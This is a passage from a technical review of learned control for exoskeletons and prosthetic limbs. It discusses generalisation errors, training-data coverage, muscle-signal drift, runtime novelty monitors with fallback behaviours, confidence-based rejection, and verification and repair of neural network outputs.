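| Unstructured, such as turning and cutting | 10 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The nine withheld from training | 10 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Eight new, deliberately extreme ones | 3 | 0.24 to 0.92 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

The nine withheld activities overlap with the three groups above them. The network did as well on the nine as on the rest, which is strong evidence that it had not simply memorised 19 patterns. But they were a mild test. The researchers stopped adding activities once the average error was close to its best value, so they already had reason to expect that leaving out the remaining nine would raise the error little. Squatting also resembles sitting down and lifting a weight off the floor, and the network had trained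 on both.

The eight extreme activities were harder. They included burpees, a mimed basketball layup, and walking on a treadmill with its two belts running at different speeds. Molinaro and colleagues report that the assistance stayed in the correct direction but became less accurate in size and shape. At an R² of 0.24, the typical error is √0.76, or 87 percent of the true moment's standard deviation, compared with 41 percent at 0.83. The researchers single out activities in which the hands carry body weight, as in a burpee. The exoskeleton has no sensor on the hands, so it cannot measure that load directly.

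The researchers also simulated sensor failure by replaying the test data with one sensor's readings set to zero, which generally reduced accuracy significantly. The knee encoder mattered most for the knee estimate and the hip encoder for the hip estimate. The researchers suggest simulating such failures during training to make the network more robust.

These failures do not make hand-designed control a safe alternative. The researchers compared their network with an idealised older method that was always given the correct activity and gait phase. On repetitive activities, the network's R² was still higher by 0.13 at the hip and 0.25 at the knee, and the older method could not handle unstructured movement. The network's assistance also cut energy use by 8 to 20 percent in four activities compared with wearing the device unpowered, although on level ground people used less energy without the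 exoskeleton, probably because of its weight.

### Ten million errors in two numbers

An average such as R² can hide a rare, large error. Molinaro and colleagues therefore also examined the error at about 10 million instants, expressed as a percentage of the full range of the true joint moment. The mean error was −2.7 percent at the hip (standard deviation 7.8) and −1.3 percent at the knee (standard deviation 6.6). They concluded that large errors were uncommon and published the full distribution, along with the largest overestimate and underestimate, both of which were at the hip.

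The mean and standard deviation alone would not support that conclusion. Suppose an overestimate of 50 percent of the range is dangerous. At the hip, this is (50 + 2.7) / 7.8 ≈ 6.8 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance of even one such error among 10 million instants would be less than 1 in 10,000. But the errors may not be normally distributed. For any distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values at least k standard deviations above the mean to 1 / (1 + k²). Here that limit is about 2.1 percent, or 210,000 instants. At 200 samples a second, the dangerous output could therefore total anywhere from zero to nearly 18 minutes with the same mean and standard deviation.

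Rare errors also barely change the standard deviation. If the hip estimate were too high by the full range in one instant out of every 1,000, removing all 10,000 of these errors would lower the standard deviation only from 7.8 to 7.1. Those instants would add up to 50 seconds, enough for more than 160 separate mistakes of 300 milliseconds each. In the NC State pilot, some wrong modes of that length unsettled the walker.

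The published error measure also does not detect errors in direction, because it compares only the absolute values of the estimated and true moments. If the true moment is 40 newton-metres in one direction and the network estimates 40 in the other, the measured error is zero, although the motor would push the wrong way. R² does count such mistakes, but it averages them with the rest of the data.

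In this experiment the hardware limited the consequences. The controller passed on only 20 percent of the estimated hip moment and 15 percent of the knee moment, and it cut off any command above 15 newton-metres. Other exoskeletons give more help. For example, *十年后，这个“外挂”将帮你走路、跑步、爬山* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a knee device from Robert Gregg's group at the University of Michigan supplies 25 to 30 percent of what the natural joint produces. A prosthetic knee has to supply all of the torque at the joint, so its designers cannot make errors harmless by scaling the output down.

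### Whether enough data would solve the problem

Many researchers hope that broader training data will make unseen inputs too rare to matter. They argue that the same physical laws relate motion, force and joint moment in every activity, so a network that learns this relationship does not need a separate category for each movement. The results of Molinaro and colleagues support this argument, because training on a handful of varied activities improved the estimates on many others.

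According to Troha (2026), *A roadmap for end-to-end task-agnostic exoskeleton control* (2026), by Max Shepherd, Aaron Young and three co-authors, argues that real-time estimates of the wearer's movement could make control more flexible and robust, and could help people with impaired mobility, older adults and manual workers. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Young urged other groups to publish their datasets so that the field can train large models, as computer vision and language researchers have done. Stokel-Walker reports that Gregory Sawicki, also at Georgia Tech, compares the goal to a large movement model trained on huge numbers of human motions.

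Data is becoming easier to get. Georgia Tech (2025) describes a tool that turns existing recordings of human movement into exoskeleton controllers without collecting new data for each device. *ExoLaN* (2026) reuses the recordings that Molinaro and colleagues released, training on data from 14 people doing the seven most informative activities.

Even so, the roadmap does not present the problem as solved. Young's EPIC Lab and Troha both list safety and training data among the remaining challenges. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) argues that the coverage of the training data limits controllers of this kind, and that they can perform worse on slopes and gaits missing from that data.

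The basic objection is the same one that led designers away from hand-written rules: nobody can list every human movement. A network that estimates moments directly does not have to name activities, but it still needs examples near whatever the wearer does next. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a catalogue is missing. The Good–Turing formula puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at

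P(new) ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (total observations).

If researchers recorded 3,000 movements from someone's daily life and 30 were of kinds that occurred only once, P(new), the estimated probability that the next movement is of an unrecorded kind, would be about 1 percent. A wearer who makes 3,000 movements a day would then make about 30 of unrecorded kinds. More recording lowers the estimate, but it reaches zero only when every recorded kind has occurred at least twice. Many of those 30 movements would be close enough to familiar ones for the network to handle. A wrong torque matters most in the unusual ones, such as catching oneself on a wet floor.

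The size of a dataset can also be misleading. Ten million instants recorded at 200 per second amount to about 14 hours of one leg's movement, and neighbouring instants are nearly identical. The data come from ten able-bodied people, so they contain no examples of how someone walks after a stroke.

More data also cannot resolve ambiguous inputs. *Architecture-independent analysis of task conflicts in data-driven end-to-end controllers* maps the parts of the stride where similar sensor readings require contradictory torques in different activities, and finds that these conflicts correlate with network error. Suppose identical readings precede a level step that needs 10 newton-metres and, equally often, a stair step that needs 60. A network trained to minimise squared error will settle on the average, 35, which is wrong by 25 newton-metres both times. Recording more steps would only make the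 estimate of that average more precise. A test for unfamiliar data would not flag these inputs, because they appear in the training data. Longer input windows or other sensors can separate some of the cases. *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation* built a test set in which identical motion histories lead to different later movements, and it gives its network a description of the task to tell them apart.

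Training on broad data is still the most effective known way to improve these estimators, and it makes unseen inputs less frequent. However, it does not put an upper limit on how often such inputs will occur or how large the resulting errors will be.

### Muscle signals that drift

Training a network on every movement would not be enough if the sensor's response to each movement kept changing. This is clearest in prosthetic hands controlled by muscle signals. Suppose a hand closes when the signal passes 20 microvolts and the wearer's usual effort produces 30. If sweat weakens the signal to 18, the same effort no longer closes the hand. With a classifier that compares signals from several electrodes, a shift in those signals can instead cause it to select the wrong grip.

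*Upper limb prostheses* lists electrode placement, skin resistance, sweat, socket fit and muscle fatigue among the causes. Arm posture is another, because the same intended grip produces a different signal pattern when the arm is raised than when it hangs down. *Low-Density sEMG Four-Finger Recalibration with Limited Calibration Data* (2026) adds that a classifier fitted to one person may not perform as well in later sessions. The resulting errors may lead people to stop using the device. According to *Approaches for retraining sEMG classifiers for upper-limb prostheses*, as many as 44 percent of users abandon upper-limb prostheses, and unexpected movements are one of the reasons.

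Recent hardware has reduced some of this drift. *A high-dexterity soft neuroprosthetic hand for daily activities* (2026) had four people with amputations wear a hand for 12 hours without retraining it. Each person gave 50 commands, of five types, at each of four times of day. Their average accuracies were 95, 97.5, 98 and 100 percent, so 10 of 200 commands went wrong for the person with the lowest accuracy. *Multi-day recalibration-free electrophysiology interface based on carbon nanotube thin film dry electrodes* (2026) had a user steer a cursor over 14 days with the same decoder, the software that translates muscle signals into motion, and found minimal drift.

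In both experiments the equipment stayed on the body throughout, so they tested the effects of sweat and fatigue, but not of taking a prosthesis off at night and putting it back on slightly rotated. Surgeons can avoid that problem by implanting the electrodes. *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration* (Lee, Cubillos and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach over several months with one monkey and one person with an amputation, who controlled virtual fingers.

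Exoskeletons that use muscle signals have the same difficulty. *Myoelectric Control in Rehabilitative and Assistive Soft Exoskeletons* (2025) finds that their algorithms must be fitted to each person and constantly recalibrated.

### Searching for natural movements that defeat a robot

Developers can search for bad inputs in simulation before a wearer encounters them. A common method in machine learning is to change an input slightly until the network fails. With an assistive robot, this can turn up twitches that no person would make and miss ordinary movements that cause failures. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a search for movements that are both natural and harmful to the robot's performance.

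Their task was scratching an itch. A simulated person sits beside a robot arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. Both score points when the robot scratches the right spot and lose points when it touches the body anywhere else. The researchers trained a robot controller by reinforcement learning until it succeeded nearly every time with its simulated partner. They then froze the controller and trained new simulated people to maximise

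−R − λD

where R is the robot's score and D measures how far the new person's motion departs from the original partner's. A second network, trained to tell the two apart, supplies D. With λ at zero, the simulated person does anything that makes the robot fail. With a very large λ, they move almost exactly like the original partner. Repeating the search for many values of λ traces a curve, the natural-adversarial frontier, which gives the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the curve means a more robust robot.

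The search found many failures among moderately to highly natural movements, even though the robot had a near-perfect record in training. The researchers then had eight newcomers work with the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it collide. The search had found worse failures than any of these people did at the same level of naturalness. One robot was easy to make fail without the search, though, because simply extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin.

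He and colleagues also compared ways of making the robot more robust.

| Training method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success with the usual partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with randomised human partners | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learning a compact description of varied partners | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retraining on the failures the search found | 0.473 | 100% |

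The paper reports that both existing methods improved robustness, but in its own figures the one based on a compact description did slightly worse than standard training. Adding variety to the simulated partners did not reliably help, but adding the specific movements that caused failures did. The best robot's area was still well above zero.

In this study, "natural" means similar to the movements of one simulated person. Fifteen volunteers rated the movements found by the search about as close to that person's as real users' movements were, which is some reassurance. But the network that measures naturalness has no memory, so it scores postures and cannot detect odd timing. This would be a serious gap for a leg device, because whether a torque is dangerous depends on its timing. A similar search for an exoskeleton would also need a simulated wearer, such as the weakened walkers of Choi and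 colleagues, and the movements it found would be only as natural as the simulation.

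## Detecting unfamiliar movement and choosing a safe fallback

No training set covers everything a wearer may do, so some designers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the learned controller's inputs while the device is in use. The monitor scores how unfamiliar each new set of sensor readings is, smooths the recent scores with a filter, and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the device switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as zero torque or a damped joint. The learned controller resumes when the score drops again.

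A low threshold catches more unfamiliar movement but also interrupts more ordinary walking. Suppose a device computes 175 scores a second and 0.5 percent of the scores from ordinary walking exceed the threshold. If these false alarms came at random, the motor would cut out nearly once a second. The filter removes most isolated alarms but delays the response to a real change, because several high scores have to accumulate first.

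### Seven networks that disagree

Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for ankle exoskeletons (*Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*). They believe it is the first deep-learning monitor to make real-time decisions about a wearable robot's assistance. They trained seven temporal convolutional networks on recordings of nine people wearing the exoskeletons while walking and jogging on a treadmill at various speeds and slopes. Each network estimates the gait phase of both legs from the last second of IMU and ankle-encoder readings.

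On data like the training set, all seven networks give nearly the same answer. Nothing in their training forces them to agree elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar input. The networks output the sine of the phase, because phase itself jumps from 100 percent to 0 at heel strike. With l<sub>1</sub> to l<sub>7</sub> for the left leg and r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>7</sub> for the right, the score is the average of two variances:

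Ψ = [Var(l<sub>1</sub>, …, l<sub>7</sub>) + Var(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>7</sub>)] / 2

Suppose that in steady walking the seven outputs for one leg are 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.79. Their variance is about 0.0002. If the wearer then sits down and the outputs become 0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.7, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, the variance rises to about 0.326, more than a thousand times higher.

Tourk and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data. They used no examples of unfamiliar movement, so that other groups could set thresholds for their own devices the same way. The filter covers about half a second of scores. In the fallback, the motor unwinds the belt that pulls on the ankle, so the wearer walks unassisted.

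### Rival detectors

Tourk and colleagues compared this monitor with four alternatives on recordings from three new people. Only walking and jogging counted as familiar. Everything else, including standing, sitting, kicking and climbing stairs, counted as unfamiliar. Their main measure was Youden's J-statistic:

J = (share of unfamiliar windows caught) + (share of familiar windows accepted) − 1

A perfect monitor has a J of 100 percent, and one that switches at random has a J of 0. They also reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Unlike J, it does not depend on the threshold.

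| Detector | What raises the score | J (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven gait-phase networks | Disagreement about gait phase | 92.3 | 0.993 |
| One-class support vector machine | Falling outside a boundary drawn around the training data | 85.1 | 0.982 |
| Seven networks with an artificial target | Disagreement about how strongly the sensor signals correlate | 70.9 | 0.988 |
| Generative adversarial network | Resemblance to artificial data rather than real walking | 63.0 | 0.929 |
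| Autoencoder | A compressed version that lies far from those of the training data | 58.5 | 0.909 |

The networks with an artificial target rank windows almost as well as the gait-phase networks, but their J is more than 20 points lower. When the researchers instead chose the threshold using the test data, J rose from 70.9 to 89.5, so most of the gap came from the original threshold.

The support vector machine, an older and simpler method, also did well, but only after the researchers had used examples of unfamiliar movement to choose its settings. With a standard setting for one parameter, its AUROC on the development data was 0.486, no better than chance. The autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, failed. The researchers had expected it to reconstruct unfamiliar data poorly, but someone sitting or standing produces nearly flat signals, which are easy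 to reconstruct even if the network was not trained on them. They then measured where the compressed data lay instead, which worked on the development data but not on new people.

The networks in the winning method use gait phase as their training target, which exists only in repetitive movements, so they cannot be trained on other movements. To monitor the task-agnostic controller of Molinaro and colleagues, which also handles turning and lifting, a designer would need a different target.

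### The outdoor test

Three more people then wore the exoskeletons on a circuit around a university campus. They climbed stairs and ramps, stepped on and off a curb, used a pedal bin, sat on a bench, did squats and lunges, jogged, and hung from a railing with their feet off the ground. Three outside observers watched the videos and marked movement as familiar only if it was walking or jogging that lasted at least two steps.

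J fell from 92.3 percent in the offline test to 74.4 percent outdoors. The outdoor figure would result from catching 84 percent of unfamiliar windows and accepting 90 percent of familiar ones, which is consistent with the accuracies for the separate activities. Tourk and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, because the outdoor test included new tasks and the offline test had no transitions between familiar and unfamiliar movement. J was only 30.1 percent within half a second of a transition, but 84.7 percent when both transitions and stairs were excluded.

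The stairs on the circuit were shallow, with steps 15 centimetres high and 41 deep, a slope of about 20 degrees. The monitor correctly classified 71.1 percent of the time windows recorded on them, compared with 88.9 percent on a steeper indoor-style staircase. The researchers suggest that shallow stairs produce readings similar to those from ramps, which were in the training set. All seven networks learned from the same recordings, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

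False alarms were common too. The monitor flagged 10.6 percent of level walking as unfamiliar, about 20 times the 0.5 percent that the threshold was meant to allow. Some of these errors probably fell near transitions. But the researchers had also set the threshold on the same recordings that trained the networks, where the networks agree most closely. A percentile of training scores is therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate for a new wearer. False alarms can affect acceptance as well as comfort. Tourk and colleagues cite earlier research in which users' trust declined when assistance unexpectedly disappeared from 2 to 5 percent of steps.

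### A third of a second

On average, the exoskeleton withdrew its assistance 0.33 seconds after an unfamiliar movement began, with a standard deviation of 0.28 seconds. The filter accounted for about 0.20 seconds of this delay, and the belt took another 0.12 seconds to go slack. Outdoors, the filter used the median of the scores from the last half second. This median reflects a lasting change only after more than half of those scores have changed, so the filter's delay is about a quarter of a second regardless of the computer's speed.

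A delay of 0.33 seconds takes up 30 percent of a 1.1-second walking stride, and a delay one standard deviation longer would take up 55 percent. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) cites swing times of 520 to 570 milliseconds for people with above-knee amputations on unpowered prostheses. A 0.33-second delay would take up about 60 percent of such a swing.

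The exoskeleton gave mistimed assistance in 5 of 11 transitions to unfamiliar movement. In those five, the assistance lasted 0.29 seconds on average and peaked at about 17 newton-metres, roughly four times the earlier estimate of the torque that could plausibly trip someone in mid-swing. Whether it endangered anyone depends on where the foot was, and Tourk and colleagues did not measure near-falls. With only 11 transitions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share with mistimed assistance is wide, from about 17 to 77 percent.

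A shorter filter would reduce the delay but let more false alarms through. Even a good monitor of this type is too slow for a stumble. The stumble-recovery knee that King and colleagues tested chooses its response 20 milliseconds after detecting an impact, before a half-second median filter could react. A device needs a separate, faster detector for such events.

### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

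A monitor of this kind measures whether the input resembles the training data, which is only indirect evidence of danger. Tourk and colleagues call novelty and danger "correlated but not identical". A controller can handle some unfamiliar movements acceptably. For example, the task-agnostic controller mostly kept its torque in the right direction in activities outside its training set, although its accuracy dropped sharply in some of the most dynamic ones. A strict monitor would have switched off its assistance in all of them, whether or not it was useful. A controller can also produce badly wrong output from familiar input, as with the ambiguous readings described earlier.

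The case for using novelty anyway depends on which movements the monitor misses. It reliably flagged jumping and hanging from a railing, movements in which a push at the ankle would be clearly out of place. It missed shallow stairs, where assistance designed for ramps might still help. Tourk and colleagues consider the missed cases less likely to be critical for safety. This is plausible for a modest ankle torque, but they did not test it by measuring people's balance.

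The balance also depends on how often unfamiliar movement occurs. If only 1 percent of 1,000 windows from a long walk are unfamiliar, a monitor that catches 84 percent of unfamiliar movement and accepts 90 percent of familiar movement would correctly flag about 8 windows and wrongly flag 99. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. This problem was far less visible on the outdoor circuit because the circuit included many squats, stairs and stops.

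Tourk and colleagues expect that a monitor trained on able-bodied walkers may classify a patient's impaired gait as unfamiliar. The device would then withhold assistance from the people who need it most, unless its developers collected data from patients or recalibrated it for them.

Engineers can also monitor danger more directly. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a system that computes which states a machine could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any is unsafe. On a worn device, that calculation would need a model of how the wearer will move.

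### Switching off a healthy walker's exoskeleton

Zero torque is a reasonable fallback when the wearer's own legs can do all the work. Suppose an ankle exoskeleton supplies 20 of the 120 newton-metres that an 80-kilogram walker needs at push-off. If it switches off, the calf muscles have to supply all 120, as they would without the device. The change may surprise the wearer, but the wearer does not depend on the motor for support.

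Tourk and colleagues recommend that future versions fade torque in and out gradually. A fade feels less abrupt but prolongs unwanted torque. If the exoskeleton reduces torque steadily from 20 newton-metres to zero over 0.3 seconds, the torque stays above 4 newton-metres for 0.24 seconds, long enough to bring the toe down in mid-swing. It makes more sense to fade the torque while the foot is on the ground and cut it immediately while the foot is in the air. To do this, the device needs a dependable way to detect ground contact, such as a force sensor in the insole. The exoskeleton in this study used only IMUs and encoders.

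### A prosthetic knee under load

A prosthetic knee that suddenly produces no torque while carrying its wearer may fold. If an 80-kilogram person's weight acts along a line 5 centimetres behind the knee joint, it bends the knee with

80 × 9.81 × 0.05 ≈ 39 newton-metres,

and no muscle crosses the joint to resist. The usual alternatives are to lock the knee or to damp it, so that it bends slowly. Limiting the bending to 30 degrees per second against 39 newton-metres takes a damping of about 75 newton-metres for each radian per second.

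Increasing the knee's resistance to bending is the right fallback at landing but can be wrong during swing. King, Eveld and colleagues (2024), in *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users*, tripped six people walking on a treadmill with their own unpowered or damping-controlled prostheses. Five of them fell into the safety harness at least once. In all six falls that followed a trip in mid or late swing, the knee buckled when the foot came down, so more resistance would have helped. After trips in early swing, too much resistance was part of the problem, because it can stop the wearer from lifting the foot over the obstacle. Even strong damping may fail if the knee is already bent too far at landing, and the paper cites a bend of more than 30 degrees as a sign of increased risk.

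The choice between a stiff and a free knee therefore depends on the gait phase, which a learned estimator may no longer identify correctly. A load sensor is a simpler guide. Shim and colleagues' prosthesis treats the leg as in swing once its load drops below 25 percent of body weight, and as in stance once the load rises above 15 percent in the next step. The researchers argue that a wrong reading lasts only until the next threshold crossing, whereas a wrong activity label can disrupt a whole stride. A fallback that damps the knee whenever the sensor registers load and frees it otherwise does not need an estimate of gait phase. It would still not help the wearer climb stairs or recover from a trip.

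Shim and colleagues also show how to build some protection in without a monitor. In stance, their controller adds a damping torque to whatever the neural network commands:

τ = τ<sub>network</sub> + τ<sub>damping</sub> + τ<sub>wall</sub>

The wall term slows the joint as it approaches the end of its range. Neither term has to wait for a detector. The damping is 5 newton-metres for each radian per second, with a cap that depends on body weight. That is a fifteenth of the value calculated above, so it can soften a mistake by the network but cannot replace the network's support. Four people, one of whom had an amputation, tested the controller. They could walk without the extra terms, which the researchers adjusted for comfort.

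Some fallbacks respond to specific faults instead of a general score. *Design and Testing of an Emg-Controlled Semi-Active Knee Prosthesis* (Ozhikenov, Nurgizat and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-cost knee that switches to passive high damping when its battery is low and holds a stance state when it loses a muscle or motion signal. The mechanism is meant to carry body weight with the motor off. On the test bench, the change to this state took 185 milliseconds on average. The researchers consider that short compared with a stride, but it is about a third of a prosthetic swing. If the signal disappears while the foot is in the air, a knee held for stance could also make the toe catch the ground. Nobody has yet worn this prototype in a published test of its fail-safes.

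A more capable fallback is a hand-written controller, such as the two-state rules of Sullivan and colleagues. King and colleagues include a similar precaution in the hand-written walking controller of their powered knee. Late in stance, the controller stops holding the knee at a set angle so that the leg can bend for the next step, but it keeps strong damping in case the wearer missteps. Using either controller as a fallback sacrifices some of the learned controller's range in exchange for rules that an engineer can read.

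To avoid a sudden jump between two controllers, the device can blend them:

τ = ατ<sub>learned</sub> + (1 − α)τ<sub>fallback</sub>

with α going from 1 to 0 over a short period. But a mixture of two reasonable commands can be a bad one. If one controller is bending the knee to lift the foot over an obstacle and the other is straightening it to put the foot down, half of each does neither.

### Holding up a paralysed wearer

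If an exoskeleton carrying a paralysed person applies zero torque, the wearer's legs collapse. Tourk and colleagues say that disengaging is unsafe for some users, particularly those who depend on the assistance. Locking the joints keeps the legs from folding, and this works well if the wearer is standing still with both feet on the ground and crutches in hand. In the middle of a step, the wearer may already be tipping, and an exoskeleton with locked joints falls over as one rigid piece.

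The time available is short. If the body's centre of mass is at height h and starts at rest a horizontal distance x<sub>0</sub> beyond the edge of the foot, its distance at time t is roughly

x = x<sub>0</sub> cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 1 metre and x<sub>0</sub> at 5 centimetres, the centre of mass is about 8 centimetres out after 0.33 seconds and 57 centimetres out after one second. An attendant within arm's reach might catch the wearer in that time. A monitor that spends the first third of a second deciding leaves less of it, and someone already moving forward would have less still.

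Damped joints would lower the wearer more gently than free ones, but they would not control where the person lands. Research on humanoid robots gives some idea of what a better fallback could do. *SafeFall* (2025) compares falling with damped joints to falling under a controller trained to limit damage. With a walking style that neither the fall predictor nor the falling controller had trained on, the learned fall reduced the peak force on the joints from 4,780 to 2,444 newtons and the peak contact force from 5,287 to 2,644 newtons. The researchers had to retrain the fall predictor for the new walking style, but the falling controller worked unchanged.

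These figures do not apply to people, because the robot learned to brace itself with its elbows and no exoskeleton can control how its wearer's arms land. A learned fall also depends on another neural network, which can itself receive inputs it was not trained on. For a worn device, the safest end state is probably a chair or the floor, reached slowly and with an attendant's help. The fallback controller has to keep the person balanced on the way there, which makes it much harder to build than an off switch.

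A device can sometimes discard only the unreliable part of its input. *PROOF* (2026) describes a walking robot without a wearer that estimates the terrain from a depth camera, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty is high, the robot continues without vision, using the sensors in its body. Its developers trained it to walk this way because setting the visual input to zero would not guarantee sensible behaviour. An exoskeleton that loses an insole sensor could do something similar, provided its developers had trained and tested it without that sensor.

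### Rejecting uncertain muscle commands

In prosthetic hands, the usual fallback is to do nothing. The classifier gives each possible movement a probability, and the hand ignores the command if the highest probability is below a threshold. This is called rejection. In *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error*, Robertson, Englehart and Scheme (2019) tested this method with 24 able-bodied people who used four forearm movements to steer a cursor to targets.

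Every threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 improved the rate at which people reached targets, adjusted for difficulty, compared with no rejection. Performance was best between 0.60 and 0.75. At 0.80, the controller rejected so many correct commands that many participants found it sluggish or could not get it to start. Their paths to the target still became straighter as the threshold rose, so a designer who looked only at errors would have picked a threshold that made the system worse to use.

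In *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control*, Shinde, Shete and Mehendale (2026) measured the added delay using muscle signals from 13 people with intact limbs. They combined rejection with voting, in which the controller issues the most common of the last five accepted commands.

| Method | Issued commands that were wrong | Windows rejected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
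| Classifier alone | 19.8% | 0% | 0.60 s |
| With rejection | 8.6% | 15.1% | 1.14 s |
| With voting | 9.4% | 2.7% | 1.68 s |
| With both | 5.0% | 18.4% | 1.95 s |

Rejection and voting partly remove the same errors. If they worked independently, the error rate with both would have been 19.8 × (8.6 / 19.8) × (9.4 / 19.8) ≈ 4.1 percent, slightly lower than the 5.0 percent that Shinde and colleagues measured. Likewise, a designer cannot simply multiply the miss rates of several monitors in a leg device. A delay of 1.95 seconds, which is tiresome when picking up a cup, would last almost two strides in a leg device.

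Rejection also cannot remove errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. At the threshold of 0.65, 7.4 percent of all windows were misclassified but still accepted. The system rejected 81.5 percent of movements it had never been trained on and accepted the rest. The classifier's probabilities were also off by about 15 percentage points on average before the researchers corrected them, so a threshold on the uncorrected probabilities does not reliably reflect the chance that a classification is correct.

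When Shinde and colleagues' system rejects a command, the arm keeps its last position, which does not help a user who is trying to let go of a hot pan. Robertson and colleagues suggest that continuing the previous movement may sometimes work better than stopping. A controller that relies only on muscle signals cannot detect what the hand is holding, so it cannot choose the right fallback for each case.

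## Guarantees about what the network outputs

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs while somebody is wearing the device. Developers can also try to prove beforehand that the network's output y will meet a safety constraint for every input x in a stated set X. Such a proof, called an output guarantee, covers only the numbers that the network computes, not how the device and its wearer then move.

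Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, developed a way to impose such constraints on a powered prosthetic ankle. Their network reads the motion of the thigh and shin and outputs the angle that the ankle should take. They used three forms of constraint:

| Form | Example for the ankle angle |
|---|---|
| Fixed bound | Always between −14 and 24 degrees |
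| Bound relative to the input | Within 2 degrees of the previous output |
| If-then condition | If the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, at most 1 or at least 3 degrees |

The fixed bound rules out large, unexpected commands that could upset the wearer's balance or drive the mechanism into its end stops. The relative bound limits how fast the command changes, which smooths out sensor noise. The network receives its recent outputs as inputs so that this bound can be expressed. The if-then condition prevents a combination of joint angles that a doctor considers harmful, for instance because it may raise the risk of osteoarthritis.

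### Checking every input at once

Testing a million inputs cannot prove a constraint, because the network might violate it somewhere between two tested inputs. Network verification works with whole ranges of inputs instead. Take the two-unit knee network from earlier, but give h<sub>2</sub> a weight of −1:

y = 5 + 1.5h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the knee must never bend more than 70 degrees while the thigh angle x is between 10 and 60. Over that range, h<sub>1</sub> runs from 0 to 50 and h<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 20. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, combines the extremes of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> and gives bounds on y of 5 − 20 = −15 and 5 + 75 = 80. These bounds don't show whether the knee can bend more than 70 degrees, because y could reach 80 only if h<sub>1</sub> were at its maximum while h<sub>2</sub> was zero, which never happens.

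The verifier therefore splits the range at 40 degrees, where h<sub>2</sub> switches on. Below 40, y = 1.5x − 10, which rises from 5 to 50. Above 40, y = 0.5x + 30, which rises from 50 to 60. The knee never bends more than 60 degrees, so the constraint holds for every thigh angle in the range. If it did not, the verifier would return a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the constraint.

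Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 96 of them could need 2<sup>96</sup> cases, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Practical tools avoid most of these splits because many units stay on or off throughout the input range, and rough bounds are often good enough.

A verification result depends on the range of inputs chosen. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, point out that the usual checks give guarantees only for small regions around individual data points. They describe a method that verifies larger regions by grouping similar data points, and suggest using these regions as guards while the network is running. A leg device could then use its network's output only when the current input lies inside a verified region.

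### Repairing one layer

When verification fails, the developer has a counterexample and a faulty network. Neural network repair changes the weights so that the constraint holds while the network otherwise behaves much as before. Ordinary retraining needs a correct target for each faulty input and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average error, so it cannot guarantee that any particular output will satisfy the constraint.

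The method of Majd and colleagues, called NNRepLayer, gives the problem to an optimisation solver. It keeps all layers fixed except one and finds new weights for that layer that minimise

Σ (y<sub>n</sub> − t<sub>n</sub>)² + δ

where y<sub>n</sub> is the output for sample n, t<sub>n</sub> is its original training target, and δ is the largest change to any weight. The safety constraint is a condition that the solver must meet on the chosen repair samples. If two layers could change at once, their unknown weights would multiply each other and make the problem much harder.

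The solver also needs the ReLUs in a form it can handle. With z for a unit's input and h for its output, each ReLU gets a variable φ that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − L(1 − φ), h ≤ Uφ

L and U are the lowest and highest values that z can take. For example, a single neuron might turn the shin's tilt x into an ankle angle, with z = 1.5x, L = −10 and U = 30.

| x | z | If φ = 1 | If φ = 0 |
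|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | h = 18 | Impossible: h must be at least 18 and at most 0 |
| −4 | −6 | Impossible: h must be at least 0 and at most −6 | h = 0 |

Only one value of φ satisfies the conditions in each case, and it gives the correct ReLU output. The objective contains squares, the conditions are linear and some variables are whole numbers, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, for which commercial solvers exist.

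Now suppose the neuron was trained on tilts of 4, 8 and 12 degrees with targets of 6, 12 and 18. Its weight of 1.5 fits them perfectly. A new constraint limits the ankle angle to 15 degrees, and only the last output exceeds it. The constraint requires 12w ≤ 15, so w can be at most 1.25. The loss grows as w moves away from 1.5, so the solver picks 1.25, and the outputs become 5, 10 and 15. This removes the violation but also changes two outputs that were already acceptable. A layer with many units has more freedom to confine the change to the inputs whose outputs break the limit.

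The choice of layer still matters. When Majd and colleagues let only the output layer change, no weights could satisfy the rate limit or the if-then condition, but changing the last hidden layer worked. With 32 units in that layer and 150 repair samples, the solver must choose values for 32 × 150 = 4,800 binary variables.

### What the proof covers

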